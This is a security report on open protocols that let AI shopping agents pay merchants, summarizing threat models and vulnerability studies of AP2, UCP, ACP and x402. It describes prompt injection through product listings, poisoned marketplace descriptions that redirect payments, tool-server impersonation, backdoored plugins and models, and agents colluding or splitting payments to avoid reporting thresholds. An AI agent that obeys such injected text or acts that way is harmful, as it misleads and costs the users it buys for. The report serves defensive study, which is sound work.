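# Security of open protocols that let AI agents buy from and pay third-party services

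## How an AI agent buys something through an open protocol

A shopping agent is software that uses a language model to find, choose and pay for things on a user's behalf. Early versions needed a private connection to every shop. This was unworkable because fifty assistants and fifty retailers would need 2,500 separate connections (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining UCP*). From September 2025, several companies, including Google, OpenAI, Stripe and Shopify, published open protocols instead. An open protocol is a public set of message formats and rules. In principle, any agent that follows it can deal with any merchant that does too.

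Existing payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. According to the overview of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), when an agent clicks instead, the merchant cannot assume that the user authorized the purchase or that the request matches what the user wanted, and it is unclear in advance who is responsible for a mistake. AP2, which Google published in September 2025, handles authorization. Other protocols handle the catalogue, the cart and the messages.

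The division of labour is easiest to see in a single purchase. A user wants size 10 running shoes for at most $120. The home page of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) has a sample listing for such a pair, the Blue Runner Pro, at $120.

### The parties, and what each one sees and signs

The user talks to the shopping agent. The merchant sells the shoes and, under both of the main checkout protocols, stays the merchant of record, meaning the business that makes the sale and is responsible for it. A credential provider, such as a wallet, holds the user's cards. The merchant's payment processor submits the charge to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which passes it to the bank that issued the card. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification Google released in April 2026, adds a "trusted surface", a screen on which the user reads and approves what the agent proposes.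 Ordinary code runs this screen, with no language model involved. One company may play several of these roles, in which case it must perform the checks required for each.

Most of the security depends on digital signatures. A signer computes a signature from a document and a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed that exact document. If someone later changes one digit of the price, the check fails. A valid signature shows who signed the document and that it has not changed since, but not whether the purchase was a good idea.

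The other building block is the hash, a short value that a program computes from a piece of data. In practice nobody can find two different carts with the same hash, so a payment record that contains a cart's hash can refer only to that cart. Engineers call this link a binding.

| Party | What it sees | What it signs under AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| User | The finished cart and its price, or only the limits set in advance | The mandates (records of authorization), on the trusted surface |
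| Shopping agent | The request, the listings, the cart, the mandates and the payment token | Nothing if the user approves the cart; the final mandates if the user is away |
| Merchant | The cart, the delivery details, the mandate for the cart, the payment token | The cart it offers, and a receipt for the checkout |
| Credential provider | The stored card and the mandate for the payment | A receipt that states the error, if it refuses |
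| Payment processor | The payment token, the amount, and proof that the token belongs to this checkout | The receipt for the payment |
| Card network | The charge and, in some arrangements, the mandate for the payment | A receipt that states the error, if it checks the mandate and refuses |

### From request to receipt

The agent first has to learn what a merchant supports. Under UCP, the merchant publishes a machine-readable profile at a fixed address on its website, listing its supported functions and payment methods. The agent includes a link to its own profile in every request, and the merchant's server determines which functions both support. Establishing whether either profile can be trusted is a separate identity problem. The messages can travel as ordinary web requests or over one of two general-purpose protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024,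 connects an agent to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other. Both can carry a purchase request, but neither by itself gives the merchant proof that the user agreed to pay.

A search returns the listing's title, description, sizes, stock, seller, customer rating, and price. The price appears as 12000 because UCP sends money as whole cents to avoid rounding errors. All of this text goes to the language model, which processes the user's request and the merchant's product description as one run of text and has no reliable way to determine which part has authority. Older kinds of automated buying do not have this weakness. Prompt injection is text from an outside source, such as a listing or a review, that the model treats as an instruction. A successful injection might steer the agent to another shoe or another seller.

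AP2 addresses part of this problem. Its specification treats an agent as a potential attacker, so every party must run its checks in deterministic code, which always returns the same answer for the same input, rather than rely on a model's judgement. A manipulated model cannot override such a check. But AP2 leaves implementers to decide how the agent works out what the user wants and which product fits, and a hostile listing can manipulate the agent during those steps.

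While comparing shops, the agent may need a service that charges per request, such as a live stock check or a delivery quote. Checkout protocols are clumsy for payments of a few cents. x402, which Coinbase started, builds payment into the request. The server responds with a price, and the agent pays and sends the request again. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) serves the same purpose. AP2's documents use the same abbreviation for "merchant payment processor". In *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, Roshan Sadanani describes how Stripe, the payment company, handles an x402 charge. Stripe creates a deposit address for that one transaction, the seller's server returns it to the agent, and the agent sends USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, over a blockchain called Base. No person confirms any step. Sadanani adds that such payments are not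 yet common in traditional retail.

If the user has an account with the merchant, the agent may connect to it to use loyalty points or saved addresses. UCP handles this with OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons. The user signs in on the merchant's page, and the merchant gives the agent an access token in place of the password. The token is limited to a stated scope, such as checkout only, and the merchant can revoke it later. Most agents still don't connect to user accounts. Sadanani likens current practice to guest checkout, in which the merchant learns who the customer is only at purchase.

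Next, the agent builds the cart. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026), Google's technical introduction to UCP, demonstrates this step with a flower shop, where a discount code takes 10% off a $35 bouquet. The same exchange works for the shoes. The agent opens a checkout session for one pair, and the merchant's server calculates what the buyer owes. If the shop gives a 10% discount, ships free and adds 8% tax, the price falls from $120.00 to $108.00, tax adds $8.64, and the total is $116.64. Without the discount, tax alone would have pushed the price past the user's limit. People often don't say whether a limit of "$120" includes tax and delivery, but a program needs this specified.

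The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, also lets an agent make purchases but divides the work differently. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, the merchant supplies a product feed that it can refresh as often as every 15 minutes. ChatGPT displays the checkout, but the session runs on the merchant's systems, where the merchant calculates tax, assesses fraud risk and accepts or declines the order. For payment, OpenAI sends the merchant's payment processor a one-time request with a maximum amount and an expiry. The processor returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant.

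A payment token is a substitute for card details. A thief can try a stolen card number anywhere, but a token usually works only for one merchant, up to one amount, and for a limited time or number of uses. The agent and the merchant can complete the sale without holding the real card number.

AP2 applies after the cart is finished and before that token is released. The merchant signs the cart and sends it to the agent. Two authorization records, called mandates, each contain a hash of the signed cart. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items. The Payment Mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor that the agent may pay for this checkout. AP2 requires the merchant to use a signing method that adds randomness to each signature. Without it, identical carts would have identical hashes, and an outsider could compile a table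 of known carts and look up what somebody had bought.

The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token to the agent. The agent passes the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the hash with that of the cart it signed and starts the charge. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout. The agent receives a receipt for the checkout, and both the agent and the credential provider receive a receipt for the payment. If the user later disputes the charge, an investigator can use the two mandates and two receipts to reconstruct what information each party had. AP2 does not specify who must keep these records, for how long, or how a bank should weigh them. The process then returns to UCP for shipping updates, delivery and refunds.

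The Payment Mandate can take different routes. In an AP2 guide published before version 0.2, the agent gives both mandates to the merchant through UCP's final checkout call, and the merchant forwards the Payment Mandate to its processor. Anyone assessing a real deployment should find out which parties receive the Payment Mandate directly and which receive it through another party.

### With the user present, and with the user away

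AP2 supports two kinds of purchase, and they differ in what the user has read before the money moves.

In the human-present flow, the user sees the finished cart (one pair of Blue Runner Pros in size 10 from a named shop for $116.64) and approves it on the trusted surface. The approval produces what AP2 calls closed mandates, which are signed consent to one specific checkout and one specific payment. The merchant can verify the signature against a credential that belongs to the user or against a list of agent providers it trusts. If it uses the list, it relies on the agent's provider for the claim that the user approved. According to AP2's specification, a conventional checkout page can often replace this flow, since the user is present to approve the final cart.

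The human-not-present flow is for purchases that cannot wait. Suppose every shop is sold out of size 10 on Monday, and the user asks the agent to watch for new stock. The user signs open mandates, which set limits in advance: running shoes, size 10, no more than $120, perhaps only from certain shops. AP2 calls each machine-checkable limit a constraint. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them without the agent's private key. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still leaves time for the task. When the shoes are back in stock on Wednesday night, the agent obtains a signed cart, writes closed mandates for it, signs them with its own key and presents them with the user's open mandates. The merchant and the credential provider each check the purchase against the constraints that concern them, and the agent shows them only those constraints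 to protect privacy. The agent may try again with a different cart only after a receipt confirms that the last attempt failed.

A user who reads the cart before buying shoes may notice the wrong model, an unfamiliar seller or a late delivery date. If the agent buys them while the user is away, the purchase constraints have to rule out these problems, and they cover only what somebody thought to write down. For example, a $119 pair that falls apart in a week can still meet a price limit.

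### Old and new names for AP2's mandates

Version 0.2 of AP2 renamed the mandates, and security studies use both sets of names. AP2 offers no official conversion, so the matches in the table are based on a comparison of the old and new definitions. They are close but not exact.

| Name before version 0.2 | What it recorded | Nearest equivalent in version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent Mandate | The conditions under which an agent may buy while the user is away | Open Checkout Mandate and open Payment Mandate, taken together |
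| Cart Mandate | The user's final approval of one cart, with exact items and price | Closed Checkout Mandate, bound to a cart that the merchant has signed |
| Payment Mandate | A notice to the card network and the issuing bank that an agent took part, and whether the user was present | Closed Payment Mandate, which also authorizes payment for one particular checkout |

The term "Cart Mandate" causes the most confusion. AP2's older overview defines it by the user's signature, but the same project's guide to UCP uses it for the merchant's signed offer and calls the user's approval the CheckoutMandate. A finding about "the Cart Mandate signature" may therefore concern either party's key. Studies of the Intent Mandate also need careful reading, because Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents human-not-present payment as an addition in version 0.2. Earlier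 studies therefore examined a design that Google had not finished.

### Owners, versions and use in late 2026

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which confirmed the donation on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a compatible format for proving what a user approved. According to Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 defines how the parties express and pass on consent, and Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that a bank or card network can check for itself. By June 2026, AP2's website was referring further standardization work to two FIDO working groups, one on authentication for agents and one on payments. Version 0.2 is a public specification with code that developers can run, but it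 is not yet a finished FIDO standard.

Google launched UCP with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart on January 11, 2026, under an open-source licence. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined its technical council in April. UCP's versions are named by date, and the specification had reached version 2026-08-25 by September, according to Rijo.

UCP has the most visible use of the checkout protocols, nearly all of it through Google. On October 15, 2026, Google opened its Universal Cart, which runs on UCP, to shoppers in US Search and in its Gemini assistant (Schwartz, 2026, *Universal Cart Launches In Google Search*). Nike, Sephora, Target and Walmart took part from the start. The launch did not cover YouTube and Gmail, which Google had promised in May (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube*). In November, Google extended direct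 checkout to Canada (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada*). Anyone may implement the protocol, but Google decides who sells through its own products. US merchants can choose among the UCP options in its merchant tools only after Google has selected them (Rijo, 2026, *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*). In September, Rijo's explainer put adoption at "just 26 sites", though that number depends a good deal on what counts as a site.

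OpenAI and Stripe released ACP on September 29, 2025, together with Instant Checkout, which let people buy without leaving ChatGPT. Stripe shipped four releases of the protocol in about six months. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI conceded in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that Instant Checkout had lacked flexibility. It returned checkout to the merchants and turned ACP toward product discovery, for which Target, Best Buy, The Home Depot and others now supply data.

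Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, but shoppers there bought at roughly a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's own site, according to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026). People involved in the programme told reporters that it had not driven sales, according to Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* blamed the retreat on a 4% merchant fee and added that OpenAI had struggled with trust, fraud and disputes. Instant Checkout, the deployment that made ACP known, has ended, but the checkout specification remains open for any business or AI platform to implement, according to ACP's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* site.

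OpenAI returned to payments on November 13, 2026, when it launched a wallet that issues its agents payment tokens from American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Access began with US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, and the card network issues a substitute number with its own security code and expiry date (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). The tokens work with merchants' existing checkouts, so a shop can accept them without adopting ACP. The shop's fraud filters may still block the agent, since many retailers tuned them to stop automated buyers. The flow is human-present for now, but OpenAI expects users to delegate purchases over time (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls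 out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

Purchases that people make through agents overlap with purchases that travel over open protocols, and public figures rarely separate the two. Birch's *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026) reports that Meta told investors in October that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent and that purchases averaged more than $200. Those figures do not show which protocol, if any, carried the orders. More standards are coming. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. Merchants that follow this advice will have to implement several sets of checks correctly at once.

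## Who can attack a purchase, and at which step

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, where they could reach it, what they would need and what they would gain. For an agent purchase, the first potential attacker to list is the agent itself. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker, whatever its motives, on the grounds that preventing prompt injection is infeasible in the current state of agent security. A merchant that receives a message from a shopping agent cannot tell whether the contents were shaped by the user or by a stranger, through a page the agent read.

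### How far AP2's own defences reach

The threats to a purchase depend partly on which parties use a language model. In AP2, a role is "agentic" if a language model handles its communication or does any of its processing. The protocol assumes that the shopping agent is agentic, and the merchant, payment processor and credential provider may be too. Standard web security is enough between two parties that both run ordinary code. A shoe shop whose checkout is a plain program therefore has fewer threats to consider than one that lets a sales chatbot assemble carts.

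In AP2, the Payment Mandate contains a hash of the cart, which stops a thief from attaching a stolen mandate to a different cart. The rule that an agent must wait for a rejection receipt is meant to stop it from approving several carts under one open mandate. If a hostile listing steers an agent to a bad product, AP2 relies on the merchant's signature and the user's constraints, which are supposed to keep the worst case "strictly bounded".

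A merchant's signature does not protect the buyer from a misleading listing that the merchant wrote. Constraints limit the damage only if someone sets them. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) examined the two sample shopping agents that ship with AP2 version 0.2. The human-not-present sample sets a list of allowed payees and a range of amounts. The human-present sample sets no constraints, and in the tests for AP2's software kit, an empty list of constraints produces no violations. A developer who starts from the human-present sample therefore relies on the user to notice a bad cart.

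The mandates also don't cover the step where the agent asks the credential provider which payment methods the user has. This happens before any cart exists, so the provider has nothing signed to check the request against.

### Attackers, access and phases

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, August 2026) presents a threat model that covers AP2 version 0.2 from setup to disputes. It describes each threat by the attacker, the point of contact, the access required, the system design in which the threat applies and the attacker's goal.

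Aviv and colleagues name four kinds of attacker. Users can deny purchases they approved or tamper with stored credentials. Merchants can overcharge, substitute goods or feed the agent misleading catalogue text. Developers and operators, such as the company that runs a wallet, can ship software with a backdoor or weaken a check. External attackers have no role in the purchase, so they must gain access by compromising something such as the network, a software supplier or a tool server. The list excludes agents because Aviv and colleagues assign intent only to people and organizations. They treat an agent as a target of attacks, but the other parties must still distrust its messages.

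An entry for the running shoes might have a merchant as the attacker, the product listing as the point of contact, and a valid signature on an unwanted purchase as the goal. The attacker must be able to edit the listing, which every merchant can do. An outsider who wants to sign a purchase while the user is away must first steal the agent's private key. Even then, the $120 limit and any list of allowed shops apply if the merchant and the credential provider enforce them.

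Aviv and colleagues also divide a purchase into five phases. The table shows each phase of the shoe purchase, with a threat from their catalogue.

| Phase | In the purchase of the shoes | One threat |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The parties set up keys, accounts and network addresses | An update changes an agent's instructions, and it stops flagging amounts above the user's limit |
| Forming the cart | The agent finds the shoes and the merchant signs the cart | The agent accepts a look-alike protocol identifier and falls back to AP2 version 0.1, losing later defences against reused mandates |
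| Authorization | The user, or the agent within the user's limits, signs the mandates | The screen shows a summary that differs from the signed fields |
| Checking and payment | The merchant, credential provider and processor check their records and take the payment | A fraudster's agent supplies its own low risk score, and nobody checks where the score came from |
| Retention | The parties keep the mandates and receipts | A data-deletion requirement destroys evidence for a dispute |

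When the user is away, authorization begins before the cart exists, so a malicious listing can reach the agent after the user's last review.

The full catalogue contains 48 threats in five families, which Aviv and colleagues sort by what each threat corrupts:

- Semantic manipulation (10 threats) corrupts the information from which an agent forms a mandate. Prompt injection belongs here.
- Authority spoofing (9) leads a verifier to credit a signature to the wrong party.
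- Supply-chain and trust-root subversion (13) plants something false in what the parties already trust, such as a software release or a directory of agents.
- State-binding failures (9) break the link between what the user authorized and what the system executes, as when someone reuses a mandate.
- Accountability failures (7) leave an investigator unable to establish who did what.

Nearly four-fifths of the threats in the catalogue are outside the family that includes prompt injection, though this count doesn't measure how often each threat occurs.

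Aviv and colleagues checked the catalogue for gaps by running a separate threat-modelling tool, STRIDE-GPT, once for each system design. All 124 scenarios it produced matched something in the catalogue, but 16 catalogue entries matched none of the scenarios. Two outside reviewers judged those 16 to be valid and distinct threats. The tool and the catalogue used the same definitions of AP2's phases and security properties, which may have inflated the agreement. A bigger limitation is that no complete public deployment of AP2 existed to test, so the researchers demonstrated the eight threats they rated most severe on a system they built. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how common the weaknesses are.

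### Why a shared tool server changes the risk

AP2 does not prescribe how a company arranges its agents and tools, and the arrangement determines what an attacker gains from a single compromise. Aviv and colleagues distinguish five designs:

- In the single-agent design, which matches Google's human-present samples, one shopping agent talks to one merchant agent.
- The isolated-tools design gives each side its own MCP server, which supplies tools such as stock lookup and price quotes.
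- The multi-agent design splits each side into specialists, for example one agent that monitors prices and another that handles consent.
- In the marketplace design, the shopping agent sees one marketplace identity, and the seller who actually supplies the shoes may stay hidden behind it.
- In the shared-tools design, the buyer's agent and the merchant's agent use the same MCP server.

Real systems can combine these. A marketplace may also run a shared tool server.

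A compromised tool server can mislead both the buyer's agent and the merchant's agent if they share it, but only one of them if their tools are isolated. If both agents take a price from the same corrupted source, their records will agree, so comparing the records won't reveal the tampering.

Aviv and colleagues demonstrate another problem using the example of a camera shop and a competitor that sell through the same payments platform. The shopping agents, merchant agents and credential provider all reach their tools through a shared layer, and the competitor legitimately runs one of the servers on it. Tool names are not tied to the servers that should answer for them, so some of the shopping agent's quote requests reach the competitor and reveal live transaction details. The credential provider also accepts callers based on their connection, without checking their role. This lets the competitor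 trigger operations that only the credential provider should perform, and the audit trail records only the platform.

All the mandate signatures still verify, because AP2 authenticates the signed records but not the tool calls. To fix this, the shopping agent should accept each tool only from its designated server, and every call should carry a signature that covers the caller, its role and the transaction.

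### Semantic and structural attacks

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, July 2026) proposes sorting attacks by what it takes to stop them. A semantic attack misleads the model, so its success rate depends on which model the agent uses. A structural attack exploits a flaw in the protocol or its code and can succeed every time, whichever model is in use. Replacing the model may stop a semantic attack but never a structural one, which needs a software patch. Such a patch does not stop semantic attacks.

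Louck counts 33 structural vulnerabilities on three platforms: 14 in AP2's reference code, 11 in CoralOS (a server that coordinates groups of agents), and 8 in Fetch.ai's uAgents framework. Five of the six root-cause classes are structural. The sixth is semantic and covers what a model does after it reads a poisoned description.

| Root cause | Vulnerabilities | Shown on running software |
|---|---|---|
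| The platform accepts content from a registry or marketplace without checking its integrity | 3 | 2 |
| The platform takes a payment destination from an unverified source | 3 | 1 |
| A secret travels where others can read it, such as in a log | 4 | 1 |
| The check and the action are separate steps, so simultaneous requests can both pass | 9 | 0 |
| The platform does not enforce what a caller may do | 13 | 6 |
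| A poisoned description manipulates the model (semantic) | Not counted separately | Not applicable |
| A chain of three vulnerabilities already counted above | 1 | 1 |

Louck demonstrated 11 of the 33 findings on running software, including the chain, and established 20 by reading code. Of the remaining two, one follows from another finding, and Louck reproduced the other by running the faulty function. For AP2, Louck tested only one of the 14 findings against a running server, which was Google's sample code rather than a shop with customers.

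### Do protocol flaws matter more than model failures?

Louck argues that "the more consequential risks lie one layer down", in the protocol rather than the model. Research on x402 independently supports part of this. In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested official x402 software kits and a production deployment and found several ways for a malicious buyer to get more than they paid for. In one, the buyer's signature covers the payee and the amount but not the item, so a payment for one item can unlock another at the same price. This attack doesn't depend on a language model making a mistake, and binding the payment to the item prevents it. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes experimentally validated attacks in which the seller goes unpaid or the buyer pays and receives nothing.

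Structural flaws are real, and better models will not remove them, but that alone does not make them more consequential. Louck reports a 100% success rate for every attack measured live, but structural attacks are by definition certain to succeed. For the nine flaws that involve simultaneous requests, that rate also depends on the attacker controlling the timing. When Louck reproduced AP2's token store with two worker processes, the store accepted the same token twice in 30% to 57% of trials under ordinary timing, and never with a single process.

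Many of the AP2 findings are also less about the protocol than the paper's title suggests. Louck classifies three as gaps in the specification, three as bugs only in the Python sample, and eight as bugs in both the Python and Go samples or in code they share. Louck says the specification gaps and the shared bugs persist "regardless of implementation". Ling and colleagues use a stricter test, attributing a flaw to the protocol only if no compliant implementation can avoid it. The eight shared bugs don't meet that test, because a careful developer could avoid them by writing better code.

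Sample code still matters because developers copy it. If the file of trusted certificate authorities is missing, the Python sample, unlike the Go sample, skips a certificate check that should fail. Aviv and colleagues assume that implementations follow all of AP2's cryptographic rules, so a threat model built only from their catalogue would leave out bugs like this.

Louck also does not compare the losses that the two kinds of attack cause. The paper's opening example, a marketplace description that redirects a customer's payment, is partly semantic. The poisoned description always reached the agent, but how often the agent followed it depended on the model, ranging from 0% to 100% across the eight models tested.

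Two months later, Louck and colleagues gave the best evidence against the July claim. They describe product text that changes what an agent buys while the purchase still passes every AP2 check. In one version, a factual claim about stock leads the agent to buy a more expensive item that the shop did list, so a program finds no discrepancy in the signed records. Their proposed defence can only flag the extra spending and ask the user to confirm it. Almost every attempt failed against one non-Google model, which suggests that training can help, but customers cannot verify that an agent has had it.

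A structural flaw can expose every user of a platform at once, but engineers can usually fix it permanently once they find it. CoralOS has already fixed one of its 11 structural flaws. Attacks that exploit a semantic weakness succeed less predictably, but the weakness has no known patch. Neither kind is clearly worse, so a threat model needs to record both, with a repair for each structural flaw and a way to limit the damage from each semantic weakness.

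Louck also proposes PCAT as a defence, a program that sits between agents and commerce services and checks their traffic, and so has a stake in showing that the danger lies in the protocol layer. In Louck's tests, PCAT blocked the attacks it covers in four of the five structural classes, but it only warns about exposed secrets, and 14 of the 33 findings lie outside the traffic it can inspect. Louck recommends an independent review before anyone deploys it. Google's reward programme for open-source vulnerabilities declined the AP2 reports based on its tiers, which does not establish whether the flaws are real.

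### Attack paths that cross layers

An attack often starts in one part of a system and does its harm in another. Mao, Wang and colleagues traced 12 such paths in *SoK*, a survey from April 2026. They listed the layers of an agent system, such as reasoning, tools, custody of keys and settlement. For each pair, they considered whether compromising one layer could cause harm in the other while bypassing that other layer's own defences. The table gives the number of works they cite as direct evidence, meaning an incident, a working demonstration or an experiment.

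| Path | What happens | Direct works | Assessment by Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to transaction | Injected text leads the agent to sign a payment | 3 | Immediate risk |
| Tool to reasoning | False data from a tool corrupts the decision | 3 | Immediate risk |
| Tool to transaction | A tool changes the payment after a sound decision | 3 | Immediate risk |
| Supply chain to integrity | A backdoored plugin silently alters transactions | 2 | Immediate risk |
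| Agent to market | A counterparty exploits the model's biases in negotiation | 2 | None given |
| Oracle to position | Small errors in a data feed gradually distort a portfolio | 2 | Slow, hard to detect |
| Collusion to escrow | Colluding evaluators release money held for a deal | 2 | Slow in one passage, speculative in another |
| Prompt to key | Injected text gets past the protection around a signing key | 1 | None given |
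| Negotiation to compliance | Agents split payments to stay below reporting thresholds | 1 | Slow, hard to detect |
| Identity to market | Fake identities earn trust and then manipulate a market | 1 | None given |
| Model to authorization | A backdoor in the model defeats a spending check | 1 | Speculative |
| Regulation to integrity | A regulatory gap enables money laundering | 1 | Speculative |

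Some weakly supported attack paths are not labeled "speculative". Three paths without the label each have only one work listed as direct evidence, as do the two that Mao and colleagues consistently call speculative. The two works listed as direct evidence for collusion over escrow are a protocol's own documentation and a proposed Ethereum standard, and neither reports an attack.

The four immediate risks matter most when an agent buys shoes. Two of them also show why the semantic/structural distinction is useful. If a tool falsely reports that size 10 is in stock, the agent reasons from bad data, and the remedy is to check the source or consult another one. If a tool changes the payee after the agent has chosen correctly, the remedy is to bind the payment to the original decision. Several other paths concern agents that trade assets or manage portfolios. The survey by Mao and colleagues concentrates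 on blockchain and API payments and mostly leaves out traditional payment systems, so it is a better guide to x402 than to card purchases.

Mao and colleagues group threats under agent integrity, transaction authorization, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) points out that this scheme has no category for a lawful seller's false claim about a competitor's listing. A seller can make such a claim without stealing a key or giving the agent any instruction.

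For payments from crypto wallets, the threat model also has to cover everything the contract code would let someone do later with the signed authorization. Earlier analyses omit this. According to *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), those analyses, including the ones by Aviv's and Louck's teams, treat the payee as a merchant identifier or take the recipient from the merchant's own payment requirements. Agreement on those details does not limit what else the authorization permits.

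## Checking that the merchant and the agent are who they claim to be

A shopping agent usually learns whom to pay from the merchant, so it must be sure it has reached the right merchant. The merchant must decide whether to serve an agent that may never have contacted it before. Both checks rely on web addresses and digital signatures, but the merchant learns nothing about the agent by proving its identity.

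### How an agent finds a merchant

UCP starts from the profile on the merchant's own domain. According to Google's *UCP profile*, it lists the merchant's functions and payment methods, the protocol versions in use, the addresses for requests, and the public keys that verify messages from the merchant's server. Retrieving the profile over a secure connection shows that it came from whoever controls the domain, but not that this is the domain the user had in mind. Shopify puts the profile of each store it hosts on the store's Shopify address, so an agent that has only the brand's name needs other evidence that the store belongs to the brand.

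UCP also has no central body that approves new functions. Anyone can define one under a name that begins with a domain they control, written backwards, such as "com.example" for example.com. Any technical definition that comes with the name must come from the same domain. The Universal Commerce Protocol specification describes this rule as a guarantee of "provenance, not trust". The owner of example.com could still publish a harmful definition.

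Agents that use A2A publish an agent card, a short file with the agent's name, address, skills and supported extensions, which may include AP2. A shopping agent can fetch the card from the merchant's domain or from a registry, a directory of agents that a third party may run. A card from the merchant's domain gives the same assurance as a UCP profile. A card from a registry proves only that the registry returned it, unless it carries a signature that the shopping agent can check.

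With MCP, the agent connects to a server and receives a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The list does not show whether the server is entitled to offer tools under those names. MCP also had no standard address for finding servers as of June 2026, when *well-known MCP Commerce Profile* (Soden and Walker, 2026) described one as a proposal under review.

| Where the agent looks | What a successful lookup proves | What the agent still has to establish |
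|---|---|---|
| UCP profile on a domain | Whoever controls the domain published it | That the domain belongs to the intended shop |
| Agent card on a domain | Whoever controls the domain published it | The same, and that the card lists the right version of AP2 |
| Agent card from a registry | The registry returned this card | That the merchant wrote it and it is still current |
| MCP tool list | The connected server offers these tools | That this server is the right one for each tool |

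### What a web certificate proves about a shop

The secure connections behind these lookups depend on web certificates. A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular domain. For the most common kind, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to place a certain file there. When the agent connects to the shoe shop, the server proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two sides encrypt what follows. Someone on the same café network cannot then read the order or change the payee.

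A fraudster who registers a misspelling of the shop's name can get a valid certificate for that domain too, often free and within minutes. The certificate shows only that the connection leads to the misspelled domain, not that the seller has the shoes, will ship them or has any right to the brand. Some certificates also name an organization whose legal existence the authority has checked, but a registered company can still cheat its customers. On a marketplace, the certificate identifies the marketplace, not the seller who supplies the goods.

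A shopper might notice odd spelling in the address bar, but an agent's connection software only checks the certificate against the address it already has, which may have come from a hostile page. It is safer to take the domain from a source the page cannot edit, such as a list of shops the user has approved.

Aviv and colleagues also list ways an attacker can redirect an agent that started with the correct domain. The agent's computer may trust a rogue certificate authority, its network settings may be wrong, or someone may have hijacked the merchant's domain records or the path where it publishes its profile. An agent can defend itself by pinning, which means storing a known merchant's expected address and key in advance and refusing anything else. However, a merchant that replaces its key will appear to be an impostor until the agent's operator updates the stored copy. Pinning also doesn't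 help when an agent contacts a merchant for the first time.

### Unsigned cards and unreliable registries

A2A allows publishers to sign their agent cards but doesn't require it, so Aviv and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they describe the cards as unsigned "by spec". An agent that accepts unsigned cards is still exposed to impersonation.

An attacker can alter a card on the server that publishes it, on its way to the agent, or in a cache that stores a copy. A web certificate protects the card only on its way to the agent. The merchant's signature on the card lets the agent detect changes made in any of the three places, as long as the merchant keeps its signing key off the publishing server. The agent must also get the verification key from a source it already trusts, because an impostor can write a card, sign it with a new key and include that key in the card.

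A registry can be dishonest, or it can return an old card for an address that the merchant no longer controls. Signed cards with an expiry date limit both problems. CoralOS, the agent-coordination server described earlier, fetches agent definitions from an online marketplace and passes them on without verifying their integrity, so the poisoned description in Louck's tests reached every model, including those that refused to follow it.

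Signing the definitions would stop an outsider from changing them, but a malicious publisher could still sign its own poisoned text. The agent's operator therefore needs to choose which publishers to accept.

An agent can also find the right merchant but get the payment address from another source. In a live test of CoralOS, Louck diverted a payment by exploiting the feature that links separate servers. This worked because the software accepted a wallet address without checking that it belonged to the recipient. Software can prevent such attacks by accepting a payment address only if it is signed with a key known to belong to the recipient.

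Aviv and colleagues rate card tampering, redirected endpoints and malicious registries below their "High" severity band, but this offers only limited reassurance. Their score is essentially the average of a conventional severity rating and a rating of agent-specific features, such as autonomy and tool use, so conventional web attacks tend to score lower. Reusing a mandate, for example, has a conventional rating of 8.9 out of 10 but an overall score of only 6.3 in the single-agent design. Eight outside raters closely reproduced the severity bands, but they used the same formula.

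### Two servers with the same tool

On the shared payments platform described in the last section, the competitor that received misdirected quote requests had given its tool a name that matched the camera shop's. The competitor returned correct quotes, so there was no wrong price that could have alerted the shopper or the camera shop.

The remedy from Aviv and colleagues is to designate one server for each tool by the time the session starts. The agent then rejects any other server that offers a tool with the same name or a confusingly similar one. The assignment must stay fixed until the session ends, because AP2's rules don't forbid a switch to a malicious server halfway through a purchase.

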